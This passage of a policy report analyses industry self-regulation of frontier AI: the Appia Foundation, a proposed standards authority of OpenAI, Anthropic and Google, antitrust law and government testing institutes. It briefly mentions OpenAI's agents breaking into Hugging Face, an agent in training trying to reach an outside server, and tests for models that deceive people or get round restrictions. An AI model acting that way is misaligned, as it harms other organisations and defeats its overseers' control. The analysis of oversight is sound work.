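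Under Appia's plan, each company would show that its own part meets the relevant criteria, and companies that build on that part could rely on the evidence. This would spare hundreds of customers from testing the same model again. But a weak assessment of one OpenAI model could also end up supporting claims about every product that uses it.

Clubic notes that the founders are writing rules they will have to follow themselves, and that they include companies whose practices the European Union's AI Act is supposed to control. Armilla also has an interest, since its business depends on AI systems being insurable. Ann O'Leary of OpenAI said that Appia could help turn "emerging frontier AI practices" into open specifications. If those practices are what the leading developers already do, the developers would be setting specifications that they already meet.

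Appia has some safeguards against this. Its host gives it neutral legal and administrative support, any member can take part in the working groups, and its specifications will be free for anyone to read. It also plans an advisory board with people from universities, governments and civil society. Appia can ignore the board's advice, however, and its members write the specifications. According to the Appia Foundation, membership has steering, general and contributor tiers, and a steering committee will decide whether Appia should develop its own full assessment schemes. Appia claims no regulatory authority and says that meeting its criteria does not prove that a company has obeyed the law.

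### What the nuclear utilities had that AI companies lack

| Body | What members share | Who checks members | What a failing member can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Reputation, accident costs and an insurer | INPO and staff from other utilities | Its grade, cheap insurance and eventually its membership |
| Responsible Care, in its first decade | Reputation | The members themselves | Membership, in theory |
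| Partnership on AI | An interest in good practice | Nobody | Little beyond its place in the group |
| Frontier Model Forum | Reputation and information about threats | Nobody | Little beyond its place in the group |
| MLCommons | A need for fair comparisons | MLCommons, which tests products | A good result to show customers |
| Appia Foundation | A need for common criteria | Nobody so far; assessors may later use its criteria | Possibly a claim that its system meets the criteria |

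The Frontier Model Forum has fewer members than INPO, so its size is probably not what limits it. Its members share a reputation but not the cost of an accident. If an OpenAI model caused billions of dollars of damage, no law would make Anthropic pay part of it. A mutual insurer like NEIL could spread such costs among developers, but they would first have to agree to take on each other's risks. They would have little reason to do that unless the law made them liable for large losses or ordinary insurers refused to cover them.

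A nuclear plant also can't operate without a licence from the NRC. Developers in the United States can train and release a model without one, so no regulator backs an AI coalition the way the NRC backed INPO at Peach Bottom. A law could provide this backing even if it left most of the inspections to the coalition. But the chemical industry had regulators too, and its programme still achieved little while members checked themselves. Backing from a regulator seems to help only if somebody finds the problems and reports them to the regulator.

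Rivalry would make it harder for developers to copy INPO's inspections. In 1979, most American utilities sold electricity in their own areas, so an engineer from another company posed little threat. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets.

The oil industry faced a similar problem after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when the official investigation suggested that it create its own version of INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out that the nuclear industry had only 26 utilities and 66 sites. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes the idea as worth serious attention, but also reports concerns about competition law and companies' confidential information. Like the nuclear industry, AI has few leading companies, but they compete and guard their secrets more like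 oil companies. They might therefore do better to use permanent inspectors who cannot work for a rival for some time after leaving, even though this would lose some of the benefits of borrowing staff from companies, as INPO does.

INPO took about five years to introduce grades and nine to help force out the managers responsible for Peach Bottom, so it would be unfair to expect a young AI coalition to have punished a member already. But INPO had inspected every American nuclear plant more than once by the end of its fifth year, while the Frontier Model Forum is more than three years old and has not begun to inspect its members. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could start with inspections and add penalties later, provided its founders agree from the start to allow inspections.

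## The 2026 plan of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a standards authority

The plan began with an essay by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, he called on the United States to create a body that would test the most advanced AI models before release. He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He said that the other heads broadly agreed with him, and he hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

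Barnes and Brundage left OpenAI before founding their organizations, whereas Hassabis still ran one of the developers that the new body would test. His position made it easy to reach the people he had to persuade, but it also gave outsiders reason to wonder how strict he wanted the body to be.

The developers had just dealt with a government that had no settled procedure. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". A developer might well prefer a month of predictable testing to a freeze of unknown length.

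### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis modeled the proposed authority on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. Under his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the federal government would oversee the authority and the industry would pay most of its costs. He expected those costs to be high, because the authority would need first-rate experts and enough computing power for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should form the majority.

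The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model that reached the threshold would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not people could download it. Its developer would voluntarily share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would then test it, working with federal agencies and the government's National Labs where national security was at stake. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get round its restrictions.

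Hassabis wanted the tests to become compulsory once they had proved reliable. A frontier-class model would then have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew.

Thirty days include 21 or 22 working days, slightly more than the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs under the AEF-1 standard. But the plan says "up to" 30 days, so a developer could hand over its model a week before release and still take part. Apollo's objection that tests just before release come too late to catch some problems would also apply.

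Hassabis expected developers to help write the first tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret, as MLCommons does with half of its prompts. Until then, it would depend on the companies for both its money and its criteria.

### How a federal plan became a private one

Leadership soon changed at both CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, and Google DeepMind. A week after the essay appeared, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Chris Fall had left CAISI, leaving the new body's most obvious federal partner without a permanent head. On 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). He said he would spend more time on policy, which may have helped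 the plan, but other people now decided when Google released its models.

Meanwhile, the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. 李, summarising a report by The Information, writes that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) draws on the same report and says that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The two explanations could both be true, because officials who already disliked the order could have cited the two chief executives' objections.

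李 reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. Hassabis had wanted the government to establish the body and the companies to pay for it. Now the companies had to act first, with no guarantee that the government would follow, and they could not expect a law soon because Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections.

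OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had discussed a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

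On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

| | Hassabis's proposal in July | The authority as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Federal oversight | No oversight |
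| Who tests models | The body, with federal agencies | Undecided |
| Models covered first | All frontier-class models, open or closed | Probably not those of Meta or many open-source developers |
| Consequence of failing | Eventually, no deployment in the United States | Not set out |
| Leadership | A board with an independent majority | Candidates under discussion |

The companies may still add what is missing. Without it, the authority would resemble FINRA mainly in being a private body that the industry pays for.

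### What the authority would do

李 sets out four jobs that The Information's sources described for the authority: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting incidents, turning the developers' voluntary promises into criteria, and certifying auditors.

Outside evaluators now negotiate separately with each developer, and SecureBio got less time with Astra than OpenAI had promised. The authority could set common terms for how much time evaluators get, what they may examine and what they may publish. An evaluator could then cite a rule that the developer had helped write.

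Incident rules would define which events a developer must report, how soon and to whom. Serious attacks are easy cases because they tend to become public anyway. But if a filter blocks an agent in training from contacting an outside server, one company might log a routine fault while another treats it as a warning about the model. With a shared rule, outsiders could compare their reports, and developers could learn from each other's near misses, as nuclear plants do through INPO.

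Voluntary promises are often too vague to check. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted by Reuters. An auditor who read a summary twice a year could fit that description, as could one who sat with the training team every day. A usable criterion would have to specify the auditor's access, such as the right to read training records and interview staff without a manager present.

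Certification would provide the accreditation of frontier auditors that Brundage and colleagues called for. But the accord's signatories are supposed to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The authority may not open until after both dates. Its founders will probably choose their first auditors before it can certify anyone, and it may then find it hard to reject firms they already employ.

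Certification would also give the founders some power over their auditors. An auditor who upset OpenAI could already lose a contract. If OpenAI helped to run the authority, the auditor might also worry about losing its certificate, and with it the chance to work for any other member. The independent majority that Hassabis wanted on the board would reduce this risk, provided the companies did not choose its members.

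### What was undecided in September

The working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models, according to 李. They wanted to add to the tests CAISI runs. Nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would share the work or whether their roles would overlap.

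If both the government and the authority tested the same model, a developer might have to submit it twice and could then publicise the more favourable result. One sensible division would leave tests that need classified information to the government and give the authority those that any qualified laboratory could repeat. The authority could write standards with a small staff and some committees, but to run tests it would need a large budget and access to each founder's unreleased models. Each founder would therefore have to trust it to keep secrets from the other two.

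The companies had also not decided who could join the authority or on what terms. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. A developer's models could in principle be subject to the authority's standards without the developer having a vote on them. Whether that is acceptable probably depends on whether the rules are voluntary.

Stan notes that no one had set out the authority's enforcement powers. A private body can refuse a certificate, publish a bad result or expel a member, which might embarrass a developer but would not stop it from releasing a model. FINRA can do more because federal law backs it.

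The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included people from both parties' administrations. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began, were candidates for scientific adviser. The group had not formally approached all the candidates, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

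The political names suggest that the founders wanted a leader whom a future White House of either party would listen to. The scientists would bring rare expertise, along with some ties that the authority would need to manage. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which links him to one of the founders, and he advises CAISI, the agency with which the authority would have to divide its work. If Barnes advised a body funded by AI companies, even unpaid, METR would have to explain how that fitted its policy of refusing their money.

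### What the companies have confirmed

Much less about the plan is on the record than the amount of coverage suggests. Hassabis published his proposal under his own name. OpenAI has said it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on his idea. Amodei has publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, which is consistent with the plan but does not commit Anthropic to any particular version of it.

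The authority's name, launch date, four jobs and possible leaders, along with the account of the White House's draft order, all come from unnamed sources in The Information's report. Other outlets repeated these details from the same report, which Stan says The Next Web had not verified. The sources seem to have known a lot about the working group's discussions, but plans at this stage can change quickly, and people who leak them may favour one version over another.

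The authority does not appear to have launched by 4 December 2026, though the companies' reported target ran into early 2027. That day, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the launch at Buckingham Palace of the Dumfries House Principles, a set of AI commitments that King Charles had promoted. Hassabis was the best-known technology figure to back them, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the principles, those who develop and deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. They therefore add to the voluntary promises that the authority might one day turn into criteria.

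### Who is in, and what would bring in others

In the invented example of six identical developers, membership lowers a developer's payoff by 2.5, so three founders get 0.5 each while each outsider gets 3. Real developers differ, but the example helps explain why the founders might want a law and others might not.

If a law made all six developers comply, each would get 3.5. A founder would gain 3 from the law, while an outsider with the same costs would gain 0.5, because it already gets most of the benefit without complying. An outsider with costs above 3 would lose from the law, and would do best if the three founders ran a voluntary body and no law followed.

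The chance of a law can also make founding a body worthwhile. Two developers acting alone would lose 0.5 each. But if they think there will be no law unless they act, they would expect to gain as long as they put the chance of their standards later becoming law for all six developers above one in eight. The three companies were in a similar position, because the White House told them to agree first and left open whether the government would act afterwards.

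Meta has behaved roughly as the example predicts for an outsider with high costs. Its chief executive reportedly helped to stop the draft order, and under the reported scope, the authority would probably not assess Meta's models in its first round. But that may be only because the models fall below the threshold at first. Meta also signed the White House accord, which commits it to hiring an outside auditor.

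Open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to download, may face higher costs than the founders. Hassabis wanted developers to work with the body on critical weaknesses found after release. OpenAI can change a model that runs on its own servers, but an open-weight developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded, so it would have to find such weaknesses before release. This makes a month of testing more valuable to the public and failure more expensive for the developer.

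Leaving these developers out would disadvantage members most if they had to delay their own releases. The gap could also become more dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have severe abilities in hacking, biology and nuclear weapons, beyond any government's control. An authority that left out such models would not address one of the main risks he had in mind.

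Hassabis offered companies two reasons to join. They would need to pass the tests to sell in the United States, and having a model in the frontier class would bring them prestige. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* treats access to the American market as the only reason he gave foreign companies to submit to an American body, while China was calling for a global AI organisation open to all countries. Market access would be a very strong incentive, but only the government can make it conditional on passing a test. Prestige is available now, but it is worth little to a company that customers already know, such as Meta.

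Faster government clearance might be the most useful incentive in the meantime. If officials treated the authority's tests as good evidence of safety, members would have less reason to fear a sudden order like the one that froze Anthropic's models, while other developers would still have to negotiate case by case. Avoiding two and a half weeks without a flagship product could easily be worth more to a developer than the authority's fees, so this benefit might be enough to attract a fourth company. But officials would have to trust tests that the companies had paid for, and they could do so only after settling the authority's relationship with CAISI.

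Certified auditors could spread the authority's standards to companies that are not members. If Meta needs an auditor under the accord and the best ones all hold the authority's certificate, Meta may end up meeting some of the authority's criteria. It would not share the cost of writing them, but it would also have no say in them, which might eventually persuade it to join.

### The critics and the companies' answers

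Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised letting AI labs police themselves, Stan reports. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected mainly to who gets to write the rules.

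Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a more practical doubt. This person told The Information that such bodies may not solve the problem of governing AI, and that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, 李 writes. The Forum's history gives this some weight. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the 2023 launch announcement, promised that the Forum would support industry standards and advance technical evaluations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among its founders, so they should explain what they could not do through it. A good answer would be that the new authority can assess its members and certify their auditors. If it only published guidance, it would be hard to distinguish from the Forum.

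Huang and Trump objected from the opposite side. Huang said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science", and Trump called warnings about AI's risks "hoaxes". Huang has a financial interest in the matter, since he sells chips to most of the industry and would probably lose business in a slowdown. These objections still matter because the founders would need the White House's help to make any of the authority's rules compulsory. In late September, Trump was instead promoting what he called "self-policing" through the accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

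The companies can reply that they asked for government oversight first. Hassabis wanted tests that would become compulsory once they had proved effective. Amodei went further in one respect, calling for a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and called for national and international standards. If the companies had waited for the US government to act, they might have had no common standards.

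This is a reasonable defence of starting without the government. Companies that only wanted to avoid regulation would be less likely to ask for an agency that could block their products. But a company risks little by calling for a law when no bill is close to passing. Amodei and Hassabis also disagree about whether a government agency or an industry-funded body under government supervision should have the final power, so each company could support regulation in general and still oppose the version that reaches Congress.

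The founders could make their position easier to believe by committing, in the authority's rules, to hand over its tests and records if Congress created a public regulator, and to support making its standards compulsory for themselves as well as for Meta. They could also invite CAISI to observe tests from the first day. A company that hoped the authority would replace a law would have good reason to resist these terms, and its partners would discover that resistance while negotiating the charter.

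## Competition law and the risk of shutting out rivals

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write common rules for AI models, they are making an agreement with their main competitors. They could use it to make models safer, or to make business harder for Meta, Cohere or a start-up. American competition (antitrust) law applies either way.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal in themselves ("per se"). In these cases, a plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". They ask whether the companies have market power, whether the agreement harmed competition, and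 whether it helped competition enough to make up for the harm.

Courts usually judge common standards under the rule of reason because buyers often gain from them. But rivals who write a standard can word it so that a competitor's product fails. Private companies and customers can sue over this and, if they win, normally recover three times their losses.

Safety arguments carry less weight in antitrust cases than a layperson might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Developers who set a common standard would therefore do better to argue that it helps buyers compare models than that it prevents a catastrophe.

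### Three cases about private standards

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) concerned the American Gas Association's seal of approval, which the association gave to gas appliances that passed its tests. Radiant Burners said the association had twice refused the seal to its ceramic burner, although the burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones. The company alleged that competitors influenced the tests and that gas utilities in the association would not supply gas for unapproved burners, which left customers with no use for the product.

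The lower courts dismissed the case because the loss of one manufacturer would hardly hurt the public. The Supreme Court revived it and treated the alleged refusal to supply gas as illegal per se. It ruled only on the allegations, and later decisions made courts slower to condemn boycotts without examining their effects. But the case shows why a certificate becomes riskier when companies agree not to deal with anyone who lacks it. If the authority's founders agreed that Google's cloud business would not host models that failed its tests, Google would be in much the same position as the gas utilities.

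Competition law complicates the use of member-only benefits to prevent free riding, because a benefit valuable enough to bring in a fourth developer may also seriously harm a developer that cannot get it.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company misused a standards committee. The society (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that most American states had made law. Hydrolevel sold a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and it had won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME about devices like Hydrolevel's. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used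 the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable, although ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The volunteers had used ASME's name, and the Court thought that liability would make ASME supervise them better. The chairman helped a company abuse a standard even though his own employer, a boiler insurer, had good reason to want honest standards. A standards authority would face a similar danger if an Anthropic employee on loan to it decided what a criterion meant for OpenAI's next model, or for a start-up's.

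*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned steel companies that packed a vote on a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring, a change that threatened the makers of steel pipes. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000 towards their costs. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

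The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. They argued that governments routinely turned the code into law, so influencing it was in effect lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed because some of the association's members had a financial interest in the result and no public body had given the association official authority. Open membership therefore does not prevent a rigged vote. AI developers may ask Congress for a law that would hurt their rivals, but they may not rig a private standard in the hope that Congress will adopt it.

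### What the 2004 Act protects

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced the legal risk for US standards bodies. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from the body, not triple that amount. The protection also covers checking products against the body's standards. It does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, or exchanging commercial information not needed for the standards work.

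The Act does not protect the participating companies, because its definition of a standards organisation excludes them. A company that takes part in a violation and stands to gain from it can still owe triple damages. If the three founders rigged a criterion against Meta, the Act might limit what the authority had to pay, but not what Google had to pay.

To qualify, a body's procedures must provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Congress explained that this includes notifying the parties known to be affected, letting them take part, and preventing any single group from dominating. An authority whose only voting members were three frontier developers would almost certainly fail the balance requirement. Those developers could still found and fund a body that met it if they shared votes with smaller developers, customers, insurers and independent researchers.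 The FSC, for example, divides votes among three chambers of equal weight.

Parts of the plan would be harder to reconcile with the Act. Reaching consensus takes time, but the companies hoped to launch within months. Hassabis also wanted the body to keep its later tests secret, while Congress wanted affected parties to have ready access to essential information about standards. The authority could probably publish its methods and pass marks while keeping the test questions secret. It is also unclear whether the Act's protection would cover certifying auditors.

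### Which joint activities are risky?

The table ranks five things developers might do together. The rankings are rough, because courts have decided hardly anything about AI safety cooperation.

| Joint activity | Main competition problem | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | The methods may favour the models of those who wrote them | Low if outsiders can use and challenge them |
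| Sharing vulnerabilities | Reports may reveal a rival's plans | Low if limited to technical details |
| Certifying auditors | A refusal may shut out a good auditor | Moderate, and higher if members boycott uncertified ones |
| Agreeing release dates | Customers lose the benefit of a race to release | High |
| Agreeing to slow development | Customers get weaker products than competition would produce | Highest |

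Companies have a fairly close precedent for sharing vulnerabilities. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal analysis on Mondaq argues that sharing reports of model weaknesses, misuse and defensive techniques is similar to those exchanges, but that discussing release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation carries more antitrust risk.

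If the authority sets a common testing period, such as 20 working days for evaluators with every new model, each developer can still choose when to finish a model and submit it. But if the members agree on a common release date, such as no releases before March, they remove one of the main ways in which they compete.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their evidence is mostly public statements on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies responded in support.

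The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, because public support for a rival's essay is not obviously one. They may also struggle to prove harm. A federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). But if the authority's charter limited the pace of development, future plaintiffs would have a signed agreement as evidence.

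Legal uncertainty may also discourage lawful cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust worries may prevent joint work on unreleased models. This is plausible, though companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to hide unfinished products from rivals. An independent evaluator could test both companies' models without showing either company the other's secrets.

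### What officials have said

The two federal antitrust agencies have had no general guidance on cooperation between competitors since December 2024, when they withdrew guidelines from 2000. Those guidelines included "safety zones" that helped companies judge whether the agencies might challenge a joint project. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. In its response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to cover AI safety and security specifically.

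In a September essay, Amodei suggested that the government could give companies a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company could work with Anthropic and Google on safety without one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was temporarily leading the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was also considering new guidance.

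Two former officials saw no need for an exemption either. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products.

By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). This is much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much smaller measure that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Their proposal has gone into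 an annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

Companies that want more certainty without a new law can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter. They describe their plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow for urgent research. The delay matters less for an authority whose founders had been discussing it since at least September. The agencies can also work faster, as in 2020, when they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

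A favourable letter would not stop a private lawsuit like the subscribers', although a court might find it persuasive. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel convened by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still preferred letters or other guidance to an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that hurt competition. Another doubted that today's agencies would handle the requests well.

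The agencies had apparently not issued guidance on AI safety cooperation by early December. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use advanced AI. That guidance covers a company's own controls, not its agreements with competitors. According to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), the Antitrust Division still lacked a permanent head in late November, when President Trump's nominee, Adam Candeub, was waiting for a Senate vote. Any assurance from Woodward might therefore need his successor's support.

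### Do the leading labs want rules only they can afford?

Ferguson's suspicion rests on an old idea in economics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a problem now known as regulatory capture. A company may welcome an expensive rule if the rule hurts its rivals more.

If auditing a model cost every developer $10 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on one audit, while a developer with $100 million would spend 10 per cent. The larger developer could support a rule requiring audits even if it thought them useless, because the smaller one might have to stop building frontier models.

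In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was damaging start-ups. Ferguson made a similar charge against AI companies more generally in September 2026, when he said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He worries that regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other.

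The newsletter AI Central makes the same case against the White House accord. It says that the accord's controls resemble what the leading labs already have, while smaller developers would have to build them from nothing. It also says that the measures may later make sense as law. If Congress copied them, the signatories would have written rules they already met. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

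The argument shows how leading labs could profit from regulation, but it is weaker evidence that profit is their aim. Because testing has fixed costs, safety rules would often favour large companies even if the people who wrote them had nothing to gain. A rule can also benefit its supporters and still prevent accidents. The critics have commercial interests too. Gomez, who called the labs a cartel, competes with them. The investment firm a16z, which backs start-ups, asked in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) for antitrust protection for joint projects to depend on market power.

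### Thresholds, open membership and shared harm

Supporters of regulation reply that it need not apply to small companies. Anthropic's policy framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but also a small developer with a dangerous model. A growing company would face the full cost of compliance soon after passing either threshold.

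A capability threshold avoids the first problem because it depends on what a model can do. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, takes roughly this approach. Hassabis's proposal did too. But a capability threshold would catch a small company that built a powerful model cheaply, which is the kind of rival that Sacks and Ferguson want to protect. Lower fees would help such a company more than an exemption from testing would, and would leave the public better protected.

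The second reply is open membership, which gives the founders less power to write rules that favor themselves if any developer can join on the same terms and vote on the criteria. Open membership would not help a company that could not afford to join or that the founders could always outvote. Allied Tube also shows that the largest companies can fill an open meeting with their own people. Limiting how many votes one industry holds would therefore help smaller developers more than open membership would.

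One objection to the belief that competition will produce enough safety is that one company's AI can harm another company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A customer who wants a fast, cheap model has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers, and a developer that spends more on safety may lose that customer to one that doesn't. Lawfare cites an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and others, who called the resulting race a collective action problem.

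This is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one for letting the leading companies write them. The law could instead make developers pay for the damage they cause, or a public regulator could set the rules. Khan and Kanter seem, from their comments, to favour ordinary law, while one of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance. Under the *Professional Engineers* decision, courts are unlikely to accept harm to strangers as a justification for a private slowdown, so developers who think a slowdown is necessary would have to get it from Congress.

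### How the authority's design could test both sides

The fees would be an early sign of what the founders want. If they care mainly about safety, they should be willing to charge in proportion to revenue, even though the three richest members would then pay most of the bill, and to test a small developer's frontier model for almost nothing. A flat fee of several million dollars would be hard to explain except as a way to suit the richest members.

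The wording of the criteria matters as much. Requiring every developer to employ a 50-person security team would favour companies that already have one, whereas requiring developers to stop outsiders from stealing a model in a realistic test would let a small company find a cheaper way to pass. The founders would also look more sincere if at least one of them failed the first version of the criteria and had to change something.

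After *Radiant Burners* and *Hydrolevel*, the authority needs to be particularly careful about refusals. It could give any developer or auditor it rejects written reasons and an appeal heard by people who work for none of the competitors. It could also publish how long members and non-members wait for a test, and how often comparable models from each group pass. If non-members consistently waited longer or failed more often, Ferguson would have much better evidence than he has now.

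These choices would also test the critics. A small developer that objects to the cost of testing should have fewer complaints if the authority pays. If it still refuses, it may expect to fail, or it may object to anyone delaying its releases. Officials who say that existing law is flexible enough could show this by answering a detailed request for a business-review letter within weeks. With that request, the founders could submit the whole charter, including any rule on the pace of development, rather than only the parts most likely to win approval.

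## Bodies that governments create, require or recognise

A government can avoid some of these competition problems by setting up a testing institute that belongs to no developer. It can also let an industry form its own body under a regulator's supervision, or pass a law that gives private auditors customers. So far, only government institutes have tested many frontier models, but most of the 2026 bills and proposals rely at least partly on private auditors.

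### Institutes inside government

In April 2023, the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. In June, it put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just warned in the *Financial Times* of a race to build "God-like AI". Also in June, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposed a national laboratory for AI safety research and testing. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in October that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute, and launched it at the Bletchley Park summit a week later.

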